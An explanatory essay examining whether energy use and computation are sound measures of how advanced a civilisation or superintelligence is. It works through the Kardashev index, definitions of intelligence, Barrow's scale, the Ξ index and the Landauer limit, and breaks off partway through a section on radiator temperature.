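# Energy use and computation as measures of how advanced a civilisation or a superintelligence is

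## The claim, the terms and what a sound proxy must do

Energy use and computation are two common measures of how advanced a civilisation is. The energy measure goes back to Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet radio astronomer who in 1964 sorted hypothetical extraterrestrial civilisations by the power they could use, to work out which of them a telescope on Earth might detect. Computation came later, and people now apply both measures to artificial intelligence (AI) as well as to civilisations. Each is a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for one that is not. Meters can record a power station's output, but no instrument measures advancement, and researchers still disagree about what an instrument for intelligence would measure.

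On 16 June 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, posted one of the boldest versions of the idea on X. Business Today's *Could AI make money irrelevant?* (2026) quotes his claim that harnessing a millionth of the Sun's power for AI would bring "much more than a million times the intelligence of all of humanity". When another user asked whether solar collectors in Earth orbit would be enough, Business Today reported, Musk replied that the project would need factories on the Moon to make solar panels and radiators, and a mass driver (an electromagnetic launcher) to throw them into deep space. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10^20 watts, some twenty million times humanity's present energy use, so the claim does not fail for lack of energy. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence* (2026) covers an earlier podcast in which he illustrated the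 coming gap between machine and human intelligence solely by comparing electricity use.

The inference from sunlight to a superior mind rests on three assumptions, any of which could fail even if the others hold. Power must translate into operations, the elementary steps of computation. Operations must produce intelligence, and intelligence must result in advancement, in whatever sense the speaker means. Musk's post makes the first two assumptions in one sentence. The news report interpreted his words as a claim about "computational capabilities", which requires only the first assumption and is much easier to defend.

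### From power to operations

This link fits in a short formula:

C = f × P / ε

C is computational throughput, the number of operations per second. The other terms are:

- P, the power of the civilisation, meaning the energy it uses each second. Physicists count energy in joules (lifting an apple by a metre takes about one) and power in watts, where one watt is one joule per second.
- f, the share of that power that goes into computing, a number between 0 and 1.
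- ε (epsilon), the energy per operation, in joules. The lower it is, the more efficient the hardware.

Computation on AI hardware is usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses the same equation but writes efficiency as operations per joule, which is 1/ε.

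Real values exist for all three terms. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) gives world energy supply in 2025 as 600.3 exajoules, an exajoule being 10^18 joules. Divided by the 31.5 million seconds in a year, that gives P as about 1.9 × 10^13 watts. This figure is for primary energy, which is energy before losses in power plants and grids. For f, Sharma uses the electricity that data centres consumed in 2024, which was 415 terawatt-hours, an average of 4.7 × 10^10 watts, or about 0.24% of primary energy. For ε, the paper uses 10^-12 joules per FLOP as a realistic value for AI work in 2026. Chip makers advertise lower figures, but data movement, cooling and idle time raise the energy used per FLOP.

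Dividing 4.7 × 10^10 watts by 10^-12 joules per FLOP gives 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second. Sharma then subtracts the power used for cooling and other overheads, and assumes that only 5% to 30% of the rest is used for AI rather than for tasks like streaming video or processing payments. This leaves between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP per second for AI worldwide in 2024.

The equation is true by definition, because ε is defined as the power that goes into computing divided by the operations that come out. Only the values are uncertain. In Sharma's table of hardware, the El Capitan supercomputer performs 5.9 × 10^10 FLOP per joule on 64-bit numbers, while Nvidia's B200 chip reaches a peak of about 4 × 10^13 on 4-bit numbers. The second figure is about 700 times the first, and much of the difference comes from using less precise arithmetic. A count of operations therefore means little unless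 the type of operation is specified, and two civilisations with the same P could differ a thousandfold in C.

### The Kardashev index

Kardashev had only three types of civilisation. In the 1970s the American astronomer Carl Sagan made the scale continuous, and his version, the Kardashev index, is the one in general use:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

P is power in watts, and log10 P is the exponent that turns 10 into P, so it is 3 for a thousand and 6 for a million. The formula gives 10^16 watts for Type I, 10^26 watts for Type II (roughly the output of a star) and 10^36 watts for Type III (roughly the output of a galaxy). Humanity uses 1.9 × 10^13 watts, and log10 of that is 13.28. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives 0.728, or about 0.73. Prisco (2026), in *Elon Musk’s plans refer to an idea conceived in the 1960s*, cites a 2023 study that calculated 0.7276.

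A tenfold rise in power adds only 0.1 to K, which makes the index easy to misread. Sharma describes humanity as roughly three-quarters of the way to commanding a planet's energy budget, which is correct on the logarithmic scale. In watts, humanity uses about 0.2% of what Type I requires. Between 2015 and 2025, world energy supply grew by 15%, but K rose only from 0.722 to 0.728.

One merit of the compression is that disputes over how to count energy hardly affect K. Sharma puts primary energy in 2024 at 620 exajoules and the Energy Institute puts it at 592, a difference of 0.002 in K. An index this coarse suits comparisons across many orders of magnitude, such as a planet against a star, but is of little use for distinguishing one decade of human history from the next.

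### What counts as intelligence

K and C both describe resources, but Musk's multiplier applies to intelligence. The best-known definitions of intelligence have no term for watts or operations.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Because this definition depends only on performance, a system that met it using the power of a laptop would qualify as fully as one that needed the power of a star.

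Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the performance view into mathematics. The two computer scientists had collected more than 70 definitions from other people, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and their own reads: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that observes and acts. The formal version places it in every environment that a computer program could generate and adds up how well it does:

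Υ = sum over all environments of 2^(−c) × V

V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and c is the complexity of that environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on performance in decision making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. So even people who agree that intelligence is performance disagree on how much each task should count.

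Legg and Hutter considered including resource limits in their definition of intelligence but decided that this would be "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computing are unavoidable, every agent faces them and the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had so much computing power. Legg and Hutter also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human for having a smaller brain. They consider intelligence per unit of computation a worthwhile engineering goal, but treat it as a separate concept, which they call "efficiency of intelligence".

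Other researchers disagree. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while "operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". On that definition, a machine with a star's energy at its disposal would lack one of the conditions for showing intelligence, which is a shortage of resources. The rat example seems to me the stronger consideration, at least when the question is what a machine could do.

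Leaving resources out of the definition also lets us test whether more operations bring more intelligence, because the definition doesn't already assume the answer.

The phrase "a million times the intelligence" is hard to interpret. An IQ score gives a person's standing relative to a population and has no meaningful multiples. Legg and Hutter's Υ is an absolute number, but it has a maximum, reached by AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. If humanity already scored more than a millionth of that maximum, nothing could score a million times higher. Nobody can compute the score, so whether humanity's is that high remains unknown. A multiple of operations therefore does not imply a multiple of intelligence without further argument.

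In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how well it performs. His definition takes into account the system's built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. The efficiency here concerns knowledge and practice, not energy. Chollet controls for both because developers can reach any level of skill on a given task by supplying enough of either, and that skill may not generalise to any other task. He also argues that a single absolute scale such as Legg and Hutter's makes no sense, because intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and people can currently assess only the human range.

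The choice between these views matters for the proxy. If intelligence is performance, a large computer that learns from vast amounts of data may deserve a high score. On Chollet's definition, the same machine's skill may reflect the amount of data it was trained on rather than its intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that performance definitions risk being so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's risks measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Here, capability means what a system can achieve across tasks, which is the performance notion. Musk's claim is most plausible as a claim about capability.

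### Three meanings of "advanced"

Whether intelligence makes a civilisation advanced depends on what "advanced" means. The word can mean that the civilisation has great control over matter and energy, that it can solve hard problems, or that its members live well and choose their aims wisely.

Power comes closest to measuring control. Zaza Osmanov, an affiliate of the SETI Institute, told Prisco that the Kardashev scale is almost the only scientific framework for objectively assessing a civilisation's technological level, which he then narrowed to its ability to harness and use energy. Jason Wright, an astronomer at Penn State University, values Sagan's version because it lets astronomers set aside assumptions about progress and state how much energy a species uses. Wright's reading needs no further evidence, but Osmanov's does, because technology includes medicine, materials and software,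 which may or may not advance as energy use rises.

Computation is a proxy for problem-solving ability, which is the sense of "advanced" that matters for superintelligence. Neither energy use nor computation is a good measure of welfare or wisdom. Philip Metzger, a planetary physicist, pointed out to Prisco that using all the energy of a planet would destroy the planet. A civilisation that did so would still score K = 1. Energy use and welfare have risen together. According to the Energy Institute, energy demand grew six-fold over the last 75 years, while average life expectancy rose from 47 to 74 years. But this correlation covers only one period of one species' history, and it doesn't show how much of the gain came from energy and how much from vaccines, sanitation or schooling.

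### Three tests for a proxy

A proxy for control or for problem-solving ability should pass three tests.

1. Does it rank cases correctly? Where people have independent grounds for thinking one system more capable than another, the measure should put them in the same order. Legg and Hutter require that a valid test capture intelligence and not "some related quantity", and they show what goes wrong otherwise: if the number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

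2. Does it track change over time? When the thing of interest grows, the measure should grow with it, at a steady rate if it is to support forecasts. In the 75 years of the Energy Institute's record the world economy grew 14-fold on six times the energy, so output per joule more than doubled. Germany's energy supply fell by 22% between 2015 and 2025 and Japan's by 12%, and few people would conclude that either country lost that share of its technology. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol equivalent, so a country that switches its cars lowers its K while its people travel as far as before.

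3. Does it survive becoming a target? Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, because people find ways to raise the number without raising what it stood for. Legg and Hutter describe the same problem in mathematics: if a fixed set of tests defined randomness, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all.

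The test about targets already applies to the Kardashev scale. SpaceX has asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbiting data centres, and Musk called them "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Using more energy would raise K whether the energy was used well or wasted, and two-thirds of the world's energy supply already ends up as wasted heat. Computation has the same weakness, since a data centre can perform any number of pointless operations.

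### Ceilings and readings

Much of the disagreement about these measures comes from confusing the most that is possible with what exists. Sharma calculates that if humanity devoted all its power to computing at 10^12 FLOP per joule, it could sustain about 2 × 10^25 FLOP per second. Estimated AI computing in 2024 was roughly 2,000 to 11,000 times smaller. Sharma calls figures of this kind "physical-capacity ceilings, not realised cognitive throughput" and attributes the gap overwhelmingly to how humanity allocates its energy. Even the ceiling is too high, because it assumes that all primary energy reaches a chip.

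A civilisation's power supply and hardware efficiency set a ceiling on its computation, but they don't show how much it actually computes. With hardware at 10^12 FLOP per joule, a civilisation on 1.9 × 10^13 watts cannot run 10^26 FLOP per second. A civilisation with a million times that power could run far more, or it could spend all of it on heating, transport and industry, and an observer could not tell which from its wattage alone. Better hardware also raises the ceiling. A chip that needs a tenth of the energy per operation raises it tenfold with no change in P or K.

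## Scales based on power, information and the size of what is controlled

Kardashev began with a problem in radio engineering. He wanted to know how strong a signal from another civilisation would have to be for ordinary radio telescopes to pick it up, and how much information it could carry. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, describes the conversion he used:

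bits per second = received power / (100 × k × T)

Kardashev allowed 100 kT of energy for each bit, 144 times the theoretical minimum for a channel with thermal noise. T is the receiver's noise temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, which converts a temperature into an energy.

Power mattered so much to Kardashev because it limits how much information a civilisation can broadcast. In round numbers, suppose that a civilisation transmits equally in all directions, and that a listener 1,000 light-years away has a dish 100 metres wide with a noise temperature of 100 kelvins. If the transmitter uses the whole output of the Sun, the dish collects about 3 × 10^-9 watts, enough for 20 billion bits per second. If it uses as much power as humanity did in 1964, the dish receives one bit roughly every 80 minutes. Power was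 therefore a proxy for information from the start, but only for information sent by radio in all directions. A civilisation that aimed a narrow beam at one star could send the same message with far less power.

Kardashev set Type I at 4 × 10^12 watts, his estimate of humanity's consumption at the time. He set Type II at 4 × 10^26 watts, the output of the Sun, and Type III at 4 × 10^37 watts, the output of a hundred billion Suns. These come to 0.66, 2.06 and 3.16 on the Kardashev index. Nielsen (2014) points out in *What Kardashev Really Said* that in the original paper the Type II and Type III civilisations transmit, while civilisations like ours listen. Valentin Ivanov, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory, told Space.com in *The Kardashev scale* that Kardashev had picked thresholds that were "easy to visualize". Ivanov said he was almost tempted to call the comparisons a publicity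 stunt.

### How Type I became a planet's sunlight

In 1964, Kardashev defined Type I as a civilisation whose technology was close to what the Earth already had. People now often say that humanity has yet to reach Type I, and Nielsen traces the change through later authors. Sagan set Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts and put humanity at about 0.7. The historian George Basalla said humanity fell short because it could not capture all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the physicist Michio Kaku added control of volcanoes, earthquakes and the weather to the requirements. According to Gurses, Robert Gray, who revised and extended the scale in 2020, found no definition of Type I based on this sunlight before 1994. But Robert Freitas's *Interstellar Probes*, from 1980, had already defined Type I as using all of a planet's energy resources, including sunlight.

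Whether humanity has reached Type I depends on the definition. Humanity uses 1.9 × 10^13 watts, which is nearly five times Kardashev's Type I and 0.2% of Sagan's. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (Ćirković, 2016) gives the sunlight that strikes the top of the atmosphere as 1.74 × 10^17 watts, and humanity's power use is about 0.01% of that. Anyone who forecasts when humanity will "reach Type I" has to say which of these they mean.

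Sagan also changed the spacing between types. He described each gap as a factor of about ten billion (10^10), but Kardashev's figures differ by a factor of 10^14 between Types I and II and 10^11 between Types II and III. Sagan's even steps make the index easy to compute.

Type II is ambiguous in a different way, because Kardashev defined it as harnessing the energy of a civilisation's "own star", and stars differ greatly in brightness. A civilisation that captured every watt from a red dwarf a hundredth as bright as the Sun would meet this definition, but its K would be only 1.86. Ćirković notes that most stars in the Milky Way are dimmer than the Sun and concludes that nobody should take the energy values literally. Nielsen would prefer a fixed number of watts that does not depend on anyone's home star. The Kardashev index depends only on watts, so a civilisation's score does not show how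 much of its surroundings it has put to use.

### Stored information

Sagan thought that power alone was not enough to classify a civilisation, and in 1973 he proposed adding a letter for the amount of information it holds. Type A, which he called the "Twenty Questions" level, has 10^6 bits, and each later letter stands for ten times as many as the one before. He put what survives of ancient Greek civilisation at C, Athens in its prime at about E, and the world of his day at H, for 10^14 bits, although by his own rule 10^14 bits should be I.

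Gray turned the letters into a formula of the same form as the Kardashev index, (log10 of the number of bits − 6) / 10. Gurses extrapolates from a published census of the world's storage and estimates that it totals about 10^23 bits today, which gives a score of 1.7. If every atom in the Earth held one bit, the score would be 4.4.

Estimates rose from 10^14 to 10^23 bits, a billionfold increase, in some fifty years, while the world's power use roughly doubled. Much of the increase comes from a change in what people counted. Sagan's figure describes what a civilisation knows, whereas a census of storage devices includes every duplicate film and backup. Even a count without duplicates would not measure how people use the information, so a sealed archive would score the same as one of the same size that scientists use every day.

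Gray also added scales for population and for the mass of everything a civilisation has built. *From Earthbound to Stars* (Jiang and Das, 2025) combines these two quantities with power and information in one Civilization Development Index. Such an index needs an exchange rate between watts, bits, people and tonnes, and nothing in nature determines one. The paper's information scale also depends on energy, because its Type II threshold of about 10^54 bits a year is a power threshold converted into other units. Jiang and Das calculate it by dividing the Sun's output by the least energy needed to erase a bit at the temperature of a hot computing shell.

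Their forecasts are also hard to accept as they stand. With nuclear energy growing by 1.57% a year, their simulation shows humanity reaching 10^16 watts in about 2636, but twenty times as much, 2.03 × 10^17 watts, in 2271. Jiang and Das explain that the higher threshold comes with a higher growth rate, but their table lists the same rate for both. Their summary gives the 2271 date.

### Entropy and power per kilogram

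The physicist Freeman Dyson looked for a number that would describe a mind or a society directly. In the paper where he did so, Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, argued that nobody can calculate the long-range future of the universe without including the effects of life and intelligence. His measure of complexity is the entropy that a creature produces during one moment of experience. Entropy here is the disorder that any use of energy leaves behind as heat, and counting it in bits gives

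Q = P × t / (k × T × ln 2)

where P is the power the creature uses, t the length of a moment, T its temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. For a human, Dyson took 200 watts, 300 kelvins and a moment of one second. The bottom line of the fraction comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, and 200 joules divided by that is 7 × 10^22, or roughly 10^23 bits. Eight billion people together come to about 6 × 10^32.

Temperature makes Q behave differently from the Kardashev index. Each bit of entropy takes a hundredth as much energy at 3 kelvins as at 300, so a mind of the same complexity could have each moment of experience using a hundredth of the energy. Dyson used this to ask how life might last in a universe that keeps cooling. He assumed that living things could adapt to lower temperatures, running more slowly as they did, and concluded that life need not end. Such a civilisation would fall on Kardashev's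 scale as its power dropped, but its members would remain as complex as before.

The weakness of Q is that it counts all the heat a body gives off, whatever process produced it. A 200-watt heater in a room at 300 kelvins produces entropy at the same rate as Dyson's human. To apply Q, someone must first decide that a thing has experiences and how long each one lasts. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver reports a survey that sorted the many definitions of complexity by how hard a thing is to describe, how hard it is to create, and how organised it is. He adds that nobody is sure what units to use for organisation. Heat output is at best loosely related to any of these three properties.

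The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson ranked systems by power per unit of mass. A person who uses 200 watts and weighs 70 kilograms scores about 3 watts per kilogram. The Sun produces far more power but scores only 0.0002 because it is so heavy. This agrees with the intuition that living things are more intricate than stars, and it removes the advantage that Kardashev's scale gives to size. But a one-kilogram kettle that draws 3 kilowatts scores about a thousand times as high as a person. The measure also wrongly ranks more efficient machines lower. If engineers halve the power that a computer needs for the same work, its score halves.

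Freitas's sentience quotient measures information instead of power, using a logarithmic scale of bits processed per second per kilogram. Jiang and Das give a human being a quotient of about 10 and put the physical maximum at about 50. They calculate that a Matrioshka brain, the engineer Robert Bradbury's idea for a set of computing shells nested around a star, would score about 25 if it had the mass of the asteroid belt and used the Sun's whole output. Of these measures, Freitas's is the closest to computation, and it does not give a machine a lower score for being more efficient. Its drawback is that the human score depends on a guess at how many bits per second a neuron handles, reduced by a factor of 10,000 for redundancy.

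### Control of smaller things

John Barrow, a British cosmologist, proposed in 1998 that a civilisation could also advance inwards. He ranked civilisations by the smallest thing they can manipulate:

- Type I-minus: objects of about their own size, through building, mining and shaping solids
- Type II-minus: genes
- Type III-minus: molecules and the bonds between them
- Type IV-minus: single atoms
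- Type V-minus: atomic nuclei
- Type VI-minus: elementary particles such as quarks and electrons
- Type Ω-minus: the structure of space and time.

Barrow's reason for looking inwards was cost. Rearranging the large-scale world takes huge amounts of energy, and work at small scales had proved cheaper.

This scale has no formula, so a civilisation's level depends on what counts as manipulation, and placements of humanity within the same few decades range from the second level to the sixth. Barrow thought humanity had only just entered the level of atoms and was struggling to hold the level of nuclei, citing fission power and nuclear explosions as evidence for the latter. Ćirković, as Gurses quotes him, put humanity at about Type II-minus. Gurses says that a civilisation holds a level when it can set some property of the objects there to a chosen value. By that criterion humanity already holds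 VI-minus, because physicists can set the spin of a single nucleus or electron in the laboratory. Nuclear reactors do not meet it, because nobody specifies what each nucleus in a reactor does.

The philosopher Clément Vidal paired Kardashev's types with Barrow's levels, so that a label such as K_II-B_Ω describes a civilisation with a star's power and control over space-time. He assigned a length to each of Barrow's levels and interpreted the sequence as a trend towards efficiency. Vidal's scheme keeps power separate from the size of what is controlled, but it cannot always rank two civilisations, such as one with a star's power that handles only molecules and one with a planet's power that handles nuclei.

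### Power and energy per operation in one index

Gurses, an electrical engineer, combines the two scales into a single ranking. Its unit is the control operation, which sets one two-state property of matter to a chosen value, whatever its value was before. A logic gate that overwrites its output performs one, and placing an atom from a vapour at a chosen site counts as at least one. Heating, mixing and propulsion do not count, because they change matter without specifying its state. The maximum number of operations a civilisation could perform each second is P/ε, which is the throughput equation with the computing share f set to 1.

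The index is

Ξ = K + B, with B = log10(2.61 × 10^-23 / ε) / 10

Ξ is the Greek letter xi, and K is the Kardashev index. The Landauer limit, the least heat that resetting a random bit can release, is 2.61 × 10^-23 joules at 2.725 kelvins. That is the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space. Gurses chose this temperature because the radiation surrounds every civilisation. B is zero for hardware at the Landauer limit and drops by 0.1 for each tenfold rise in the energy per operation.

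Two civilisations that each use 10^16 watts both have K = 1, even if one computes far more than the other. If the first spends 10^-12 joules on each operation, it can perform 10^28 operations a second, which gives it a B of −1.06 and a Ξ of −0.06. If the second spends only 10^-18 joules, it can perform a million times as many, or 10^34 a second, and has a B of −0.46 and a Ξ of 0.54. To match the second's rate with its present hardware, the first would need 10^22 watts, which is more than halfway from Type I to Type II on Kardashev's logarithmic scale.

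Humanity's own Ξ depends heavily on which operation one picks. Gurses charges all of humanity's present power to one activity at a time, and with K at 0.73 throughout the results are:

| Operation | Energy per operation (joules) | B | Ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit specified by a ribosome building a designed protein | 1.0 × 10^-18 | −0.46 | 0.27 |
| One switching of a logic gate | 1.5 × 10^-15 | −0.78 | −0.05 |
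| One bit of a result on the El Capitan supercomputer | 5.9 × 10^-13 | −1.04 | −0.31 |
| One bit written to a solid-state drive | 1.0 × 10^-9 | −1.36 | −0.63 |
| One transistor made in a chip factory | 1.7 × 10^-3 | −1.98 | −1.25 |

The energies include losses in power stations and grids. Ξ falls by 1.5 from the top row to the bottom row, which corresponds to a factor of more than 10^15 in operations. This drop is several times the 0.27 gap between humanity and Type I. Gurses accepts that different classes of operation are not interchangeable and gives each its own score. The rows for the logic gate and the supercomputer are the relevant ones for computing, but even those differ by a factor of about 400, because moving data and running a whole machine use far more energy than switching one gate.

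Barrow and Vidal had both linked smaller scales with lower energy use, and Gurses tests whether physics supports the link. Setting a two-state property that was random beforehand removes one bit of entropy, and at least that much entropy has to leave as heat. The amount depends on the number of possible states, not on the size of the object. At the same temperature, the minimum heat released is therefore the same for a hand-sized switch, an atom and a nuclear spin.

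Going smaller can even increase the energy needed, because squeezing a particle into a small space takes energy. For an electron confined to the width of an atom, Gurses puts this at 6.1 × 10^-19 joules, some 23,000 times the minimum at the background temperature. A device might recover that energy instead of losing it as heat, so the figure is a model estimate, not a hard limit. In practice, smaller devices have used less energy. The energy of switching has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, and Gurses attributes around 5 of these to miniaturisation. But shrinking devices only brought hardware closer to the minimum and did not lower the minimum itself. Control of nuclei helps in other ways, as a source of power and as dense storage. For the same mass of fuel consumed each second, fusing hydrogen instead of burning it adds 0.76 to K.

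Ξ therefore cannot exceed Kardashev's index, K, for operations that reset random bits and radiate their heat into the present sky. B shows how far a civilisation's hardware falls short of that limit. By Gurses's figures, reaching Type I with present-day logic gates would raise humanity's Ξ by 0.27, while reducing the gates' energy use to the thermal minimum at room temperature would raise it by 0.57.

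Ξ improves on K as a measure of computing capacity, but it does not measure intelligence. Gurses notes that a random pattern and a working machine count equally if they have the same number of specified bits. Ξ does not reflect how operations depend on one another either. A civilisation that had a galaxy's power and computed at the thermal minimum energy per operation near 3 kelvins could perform 3.5 × 10^58 operations a second, but light would take about 50,000 years to cross the radiator it needed to shed its heat. Its parts could hardly work together on a problem whose steps must be done in order. Ξ also excludes reversible computing, which erases nothing and so has no fixed minimum energy per step.

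### A scale for detection

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, has argued both for and against keeping Kardashev's types. He argued against them in a 2006 paper with Bradbury, *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence). The paper starts from the historian Steven Dick's principle that cultures will improve their intelligence wherever they can. If so, an advanced civilisation wants computation, and the number of bits it can process with a given amount of energy is that energy divided by kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the computer's temperature. Colder computers can therefore process more bits per joule. For this reason, Ćirković and Bradbury expect such civilisations to drift towards the cold outer regions of the Galaxy, and they conclude that astronomers "should either entirely abandon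 or significantly modify" Kardashev's classification.

The physics is sound, but temperature alone is a weak objection to the scale. Cooling a computer from 300 kelvins to the temperature of the microwave background yields about 110 times as many bits per joule, equivalent to a rise of 0.2 on an index whose types are 1.0 apart. Differences in hardware matter more, as the two civilisations at 10^16 watts show. The assumption about motive poses a larger challenge, because a civilisation that cares about operations and can get them by improving its machines may have no reason to climb from one type to the next. But Ćirković and Bradbury admit that the preferences of such communities are entirely unknown, and Dick's principle is a conjecture about them.

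In his review for the scale's fiftieth anniversary, Ćirković mainly defends it. He argues that Kardashev offered "a practical guideline for what could be expected in the course of SETI searches" and never claimed deep insight into alien minds. Matter in the universe is clumped into planets, stars and galaxies, so a coarse scale with steps at those sizes suits a search. Large users of energy are also easier to find. He argues that a civilisation managing five planetary systems is at least as detectable as five that manage one each, because traffic and signals between the systems add to what a telescope might see. One Type III civilisation would be a better target than a hundred or a thousand at humanity's level, and perhaps better than a million.

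Ćirković does not extend the claim to complexity. He writes that small structures can be more complex than large ones, and that it is uncertain whether civilisations have a well-defined complexity at all. This limits how far his defence supports using power as a measure of intelligence.

Ćirković's review describes two fictional civilisations that an astronomer using the scale would miss or misclassify. In the first, from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, people have uploaded themselves into tiny, efficient computers that give off almost no detectable waste heat. They have advanced science and could rebuild planets, but see no reason to. The second is the vanished Krell of the film *Forbidden Planet*, who left a machine of about 33,000 cubic kilometres, with almost unlimited power, hidden underground. Ćirković considers such cases too rare and bizarre to matter much in practice, and is struck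 by how few of them scientists and novelists have thought up. But the number of exceptions people have imagined doesn't show how common they are among real civilisations. If most civilisations were efficient and quiet, a search for large users of energy would not find them.

Some rival schemes try to avoid equating size with advancement. Csaba Kecskes sorts civilisations by where they live and how they handle transport, communication, materials and energy, but Ćirković considers this system too complicated to be widely adopted. Zoltán Galántai ranks civilisations by what they can survive, from those that a local disaster could destroy to those that nothing could destroy. This seems closer to what many people mean by advanced, but resilience would be hard to detect with a telescope. Galántai also concedes that the higher levels go with wider settlement of space, which reintroduces much of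 what Kardashev measured.

In Prisco's article, Osmanov defends the scale as almost the only scientific framework for an objective assessment, and his defence is strongest on measurement. Two observers who agree on a civilisation's power will agree on its K, but Barrow's levels and composite indices don't guarantee such agreement. Power use can also be detected, because a civilisation that uses energy must give off waste heat, and an infrared telescope could in principle measure the heat's amount and temperature. The temperature would determine the minimum energy per operation. To find the actual energy per operation, Gurses explains, the observer would also need to know how many operations the civilisation was performing, which can't be worked out from its heat.

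## How many operations a watt can buy

The Landauer limit on the energy needed to reset a random bit is the firmest link between power and computation, because it follows from the second law of thermodynamics and does not depend on the hardware. Rolf Landauer published the argument for it in 1961. The limit applies only to operations that destroy information, however, and a computer can in principle avoid almost all such operations.

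### The cost of erasing a bit

The limit follows in three steps.

1. A random bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the bit has an entropy of k ln 2, or 9.6 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin.
2. Erasing the bit sets it to 0, whatever it was before. One possible state remains, and k ln 1 is zero, so the erasure has removed k ln 2 of entropy from the bit.
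3. Total entropy cannot fall, so at least k ln 2 must appear somewhere else. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T adds Q/T of entropy to them. If the entropy leaves as heat, Q must therefore be at least kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, kT ln 2 is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures.

The physicist Seth Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the laws of motion never take two different states of an isolated system to the same state, so the information in an erased bit must still exist somewhere. It may be in another part of the memory, in which case the computer has only moved the bit, or in the random motion of molecules, in which case entropy has gone up.

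The mathematician John von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must release kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information have to. A NOT gate loses none, because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can be worked out from the output. An AND gate does lose information. It gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 doesn't show which of the other three combinations went in.

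In 2012 Bérut and colleagues tested the limit on a single colloidal bead, a tiny particle suspended in a liquid. The bead could sit in either of two wells, so it acted as a one-bit memory. Gurses reports that they approached the limit as they moved the bead into one of the wells more slowly. This supports the idea that a real device can come close to the limit, at least when it works slowly.

Fast, reliable switches usually release more heat per operation than the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. A switch needs an energy barrier to stop thermal motion from flipping it by accident, and completing N operations without such an error takes a barrier of about kT ln N. In Gurses's example, a switch that operates 10^13 times a second for about the age of the universe needs a barrier of 71 kT, roughly a hundred times the Landauer limit. A switch that discards its barrier energy at every operation releases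 all of it as heat. A switch driven slowly enough can be just as reliable and release only about kT ln 2, so the higher figure is a practical reference rather than a physical minimum.

Some philosophers have disputed the limit itself. Orly Shenker argued that a deterministic computer passes through a single chain of states, so two possible histories never merge and Landauer's argument doesn't apply. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, replies that this does not remove the limit, because a device built to erase either value must at some point let the bit move freely between the two, which wastes energy even if the value was known all along. He compares this to letting a gas expand into a vacuum without making it push anything. Bennett accepts that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. This is an advantage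 when setting a limit on computing, since a civilisation could beat the limit only by breaking the second law.

The limit strictly concerns the entropy a computer must expel, and expressing it as energy assumes that the entropy leaves as heat, as it does in present computers. Gurses cites work by Vaccaro and Barnett showing that a device can instead transfer the entropy to a reservoir of spins, which uses angular momentum. A civilisation with a large enough stock of ordered matter could also use that matter as a sink until it ran out.

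### Colder computers need larger radiators

A joule can erase a hundred times as many bits at 3 kelvins as at 300, but only if the heat ends up in surroundings at 3 kelvins. If an engineer cools a chip to 3 kelvins inside a laboratory at 300, each erasure can release a hundredth as much heat. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvins to 300, and that work brings the total energy per erasure back to the room-temperature limit.

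To benefit from the cold, a civilisation has to radiate its heat into space at a low temperature, and cold surfaces radiate very little. The net power that a sphere of radius R can radiate is

P = 4πR² × σ × (T⁴ − T₀⁴)

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and T₀ is 2.725 kelvins, the temperature of the microwave background. Each square metre gives off about 460 watts at 300 kelvins, but only 1.5 millionths of a watt at 3 kelvins, where the background returns about two-thirds of what the surface emits.

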